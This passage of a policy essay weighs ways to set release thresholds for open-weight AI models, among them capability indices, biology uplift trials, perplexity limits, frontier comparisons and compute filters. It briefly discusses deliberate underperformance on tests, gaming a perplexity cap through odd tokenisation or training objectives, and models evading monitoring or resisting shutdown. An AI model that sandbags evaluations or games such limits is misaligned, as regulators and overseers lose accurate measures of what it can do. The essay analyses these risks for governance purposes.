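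Training a model for a test usually raises its score, so a developer who wants to stay under a limit would rather have the model score badly on purpose. A regulator would have to watch for this, whereas researchers who compare models worry about inflated scores. Inflated scores could also keep a harmless model closed. Phi-4 scores 131.0 on the ECI, one point above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though users on LM Arena clearly preferred Claude.

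A single score also doesn't separate narrow models from general ones. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an ECI of 95.6. Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama scores about the same, at 96.0, but is much worse at programming. The index averages DeepSeek Coder's programming ability with its weaker results on other tests. A model that reads only DNA could not take most of the tests. An index limit would therefore let nearly every narrow model through, including any that are dangerous.

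Separate scores for each field, like the cybersecurity version of the ECI, would help. If the regulator set a limit for each field, such as biology or cybersecurity, the number of limits a model came close to would also roughly measure how general it is. But each field has fewer benchmarks, so the intervals would be wider than those in the table.

### Tests for particular dangers

Developers and governments already test models for specific dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. In their safety frameworks, some developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping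 people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

These frameworks are if-then commitments: if a model reaches the named ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before deploying it. This requirement does little for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards after release. For open models, the commitment therefore amounts to a ban on publishing any model that tests positive for the dangerous capability.

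A trial that compares novices with and without the model measures the harm directly, so it works for both narrow and general models, regardless of compute or size. But it is slow and expensive. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the usual statistical formula gives about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 20 people per group would usually miss it, and the regulator might take the result as proof of safety.

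The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy made a more general criticism in a call for research proposals, judging that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected. Approaches like the safety commitments that sixteen AI companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul rely on accurate evaluations.

Testers' limited access to models is one weakness of a capability threshold. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about that model's release, expressed a suspicion that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested it with only shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post argued that users with more time and later techniques might bring out abilities that evaluators with shallow access had missed. The developer of a closed model can respond when that happens, but for an open model the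 regulator would need far deeper access before release than outside testers usually get, including the ability to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself.

### Comparing a model with other models

Regulators could compare each model with the strongest ones instead of choosing a level of ability. The EU's AI Act already does this in Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities. Maldonado notes that a developer can therefore rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

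As a release rule, this would let developers publish anything sufficiently far behind the best model. Suppose the required gap were 14 ECI points. In December 2024, when o1 led with 142.7, the limit would have been 128.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, which would have raised the limit to 144.6, so developers could have published models as capable as o1 after 15 months. In general, the delay is

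delay = g / v

where g is the required gap in points and v is the yearly rise in the best score. Better algorithms for small models don't shorten it. Faster progress at the frontier does. If the best score rose by 28 points a year, the same gap would last only six months.

This rule formalizes the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends. It gives defenders about the same time to adapt to every capability, whether they need a month or ten years, and it eventually allows the release of every dangerous capability. It also requires agreement on which models count as the most advanced, since laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released.

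A limit can also be set relative to the best open model. The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule never restricted publication, but the same reasoning applies to release limits, because keeping a model closed protects little if a stronger one is already available to everyone.

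Under a release rule built on that logic, a developer could publish any model no stronger than the best open one. If every country applied the rule exactly, open models would stop getting stronger. In practice, releases from countries that did not apply it would raise the limit. Open models went from DeepSeek-R1's 139.7 in January 2025 to Kimi K3's 157.3 in July 2026, and the rule would have let American companies release models just as strong. Even if every country took part, measurement error could push the limit up, because a model that scored slightly too low in testing could be published and become the new point of comparison.

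The comparison also ignores size. A 30-billion-parameter model that matches an open model with a trillion parameters does not raise the best open score, but many more people can run it, on hardware that no regulator can see. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, so the regulator would have to compare models field by field.

### Human ability as the standard

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, uses human cognitive performance as a standard. According to the summary published by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding that standard across a broad range of domains or tasks. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban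 the development and deployment of both kinds. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

Two parts of the definition suit open weights. The phrase "a broad range" makes generality part of the test, which an index score does not, and "can easily be modified" covers what users might do after downloading a model. The bill's summary doesn't define "easily". For a release rule, a regulator could define it by setting a budget for modifications, for example by asking what a skilled team could make of the model with a tenth of its original training compute.

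The standard is far too high to be the only release rule. A model could give real help to someone making a pathogen and still do much worse than people at most other work. The agency's planned monitoring for particular dangers, such as unauthorised cyberattacks and resisting shutdown, is better suited to release decisions. Maldonado wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a similar but less severe definition, based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, which the centre would update regularly.

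### The perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that is simpler than any set of tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. For a text of n tokens that the model has not seen,

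log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)

where p1 is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. The same quantity, measured before any post-training, is the pretraining loss.

OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, measured on its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for current models and 0.76 for a newer one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37% and the newest model about 47%. Pachocki links 0.99 to fluent conversation, 0.91 to useful step-by-step reasoning, scores below 0.8 to large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and 0.76 to solutions to open mathematical problems. He expects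 more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects nobody may be testing for them.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay above them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a named milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Then the next limit would apply. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

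Pachocki wants to use log-perplexity to pace development, but it could also decide releases. A developer could publish a model only if its log-perplexity were above some value. This has advantages over a FLOP threshold. The scale has stayed the same for years, while benchmarks have been replaced. Anyone who downloads an open base model can measure its perplexity, but not its training compute. And better pretraining algorithms don't let a stronger model evade the limit, because they lower its perplexity too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a personal comment by an employee of the testing organisation METR, who called the measure much better than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from compute efficiency.

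Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Laboratories measure it on their own data, so they can't compare numbers directly. It doesn't measure what a model can do in practice. It leaves out gains made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near that limit a tiny improvement might correspond to a large jump in ability.

Others questioned OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that its shape came partly from OpenAI measuring the models on code, since recent models train on more of it. *Don't Worry About the Vase* noted that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph might not correct for this. But the blog still found the measure useful, as did METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called it a natural metric for setting limits.

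### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. According to oaoage, the reasons were that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that choices about training and the test format can change the number, and that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same article, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

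In Kaplan's examples, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The OpenAI models differ even more.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A release threshold of 0.90 would have let OpenAI publish the weights of o3, the strongest of the four models, but not those of GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. OpenAI could also have released GPT-4, at about 0.91. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Those two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

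### How fast a perplexity limit drifts

These examples come from two companies and include the invention of reasoning models, which may not happen twice. Ivanov measured the drift more systematically, in the study of open models whose 52% result bears on the pretraining-only estimates of catch-up. The study took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to one trillion parameters, and fitted a straight-line relationship:

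ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c measures how much the score rises each year among models whose base versions predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52%. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

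Ivanov corrected for differences in tokenisation and used only text from after the models' training cutoffs. The result barely changed whether perplexity was measured on web pages, code or other text, which partly addresses Ord's worry about code.

A release threshold on perplexity would therefore also allow more capable models over time, with the limit rising at about half the speed of the open frontier. If it allowed models scoring up to 145 this year, it would allow models scoring about 152 next year and 159 the year after (155 to 163 within Ivanov's interval). GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7 in April 2026, could be released in roughly two years. This happens because a limit on any single ingredient slows only the progress that depends on that ingredient, and developers keep improving everything else.

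The 6.9-point estimate might be too low if such a limit were in force. All 19 models already reasoned at length, so the estimate leaves out jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o1. Developers would also put more effort into post-training once the limit ruled out better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and warns that it might not hold if post-training became the only way to improve models. The sample is also small, at 19 models over 18 months, and keeping only one laboratory's models changed the estimate noticeably, though the 52% stayed within the error bars.

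Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that companies could deliberately game a perplexity limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, such as splitting text into tokens in an unusual way or training the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover any hidden ability. A release rule needs this step even more, because anyone who downloads the model could do the same extra training.

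They don't consider comparison between companies a serious problem, since a competent third party could build a shared test set. Overall they favour a perplexity limit, partly because companies could add other limits to it later. But they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit on publication would come too late, at least for any open base model that is already strong enough.

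Anthropic's alternative is to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two matter mainly for supervising closed models. A model's ability to evade its developer's monitoring makes little difference once its weights are public and nobody is monitoring it.

### What a test before release can't see

A capability test can only be run on a trained model. Caputo notes that while larger pretraining runs were driving progress, regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the developer's inputs, and could prepare. Reinforcement learning makes that harder. Waiting for the test is acceptable for a release threshold, because publication comes after training anyway. But the developer has to pay for training before learning whether anyone will be allowed to download the model. A university, which can't easily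 sell access instead, might lose the whole investment, so it would probably train a model weak enough to stay safely under the threshold.

Improvement after release is harder to deal with. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, that equals 8 to 16 months of progress, and users of open weights can do the post-training themselves.

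DeepSeek's models show how this could defeat a test. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, has an ECI of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, which applied reinforcement learning to the same base model, came out less than a month later and scored 139.7. If a regulator had set the limit at 137, V3 would have passed under either the lenient or the strict rule. Once its weights were public, anyone with the skill and about a fifth of the original compute could have made a model above the limit.

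The regulator therefore has to test what a model could become. With C for the tested score, C* for the limit and m for the gain that users might add, the rule would be

publish only if C + m < C*

With m at 6.6, the difference between V3 and R1, a limit of 142.7 means that a base model must score below about 136. The margin can't stay at 6.6 because post-training methods keep improving. If new methods worked as well on old base models as on new ones, Ivanov's trend would add 6.9 points a year, so a model published in 2026 might gain another 14 points by 2028 with no change to its pretraining. That estimate is probably too high, since newer base models may have training data that suit the newer methods better. Still, if regulators measure capability only on the day of release, the limit loosens over time for models that are already out.

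Before deciding, regulators could do some post-training themselves, using the best available methods to target the abilities they fear. They could then measure m instead of guessing it, though only for methods that exist at the time. This would also cost much more than a benchmark run. Repeating reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's for every large open model would take a large share of a laboratory's budget.

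### Compute as a filter, tests as the decision

Testing every model this thoroughly is not feasible, so Heim and Koessler use compute as the first filter and evaluations to determine what the developer must do. They allow precautions based on compute alone, provided a regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

If this approach were applied to publication, a developer whose model exceeded the filter would keep the weights closed until the tests were done, then publish them if the model passed. A regulator can correct a mistaken delay by allowing publication a month later, but can't undo a mistaken release. The arrangement also makes it easier to choose the threshold. Harmless models caught by a low filter only have to be tested, so regulators can set it much lower than a plain release threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, they would have had to test 50 to 100 models by mid-2025, based on the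 MIRI treaty's estimate.

Models below the filter aren't tested, so for them the hybrid works like a fixed release threshold and weakens at the same rate. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is a likely example. If its training took about as much compute as that of the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, it used less than 10^24 FLOP. Even ten times as much would leave it under a filter of 10^25. A country with that filter and a limit at o1's score would never have tested the model, although the best estimate of its score is above the limit. Distillation and reinforcement learning make such cases more likely. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning had added at most about 14%, but R1-Zero exceeded that share.

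Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and expect laws other than the rules for general models to deal with part of the problem. That is reasonable for a model trained only on DNA, which a lower threshold like the 10^23 operations in the Biden order can catch. It is less convincing for a small general model that has become good at biology, because no separate law covers it and the danger can't be detected from its compute. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to cover widely used models. An open-weight model would meet that test only after many people had already downloaded it.

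Benchmarks that a computer can mark could close some of the gap because they cost little to run. Scher estimated the cost of running Qwen3-30B-A3B through the Artificial Analysis index at $38, far less than a trial with 200 novices. Regulators could require automatic screening of every general model before publication, whatever its compute, and reserve the expensive trials and test fine-tuning for models that score near the limit. *Transformer*'s objection about the cost of testing thousands of harmless models is much weaker at that price.

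Screening would still miss developers who make a model fail the tests on purpose, narrow models that the benchmarks don't cover, and anyone who publishes anonymously. Regulators could also test small open models after release, since anyone can download them. They could no longer stop those models, but they would learn how capable models below the filter had become and could lower it for later ones.
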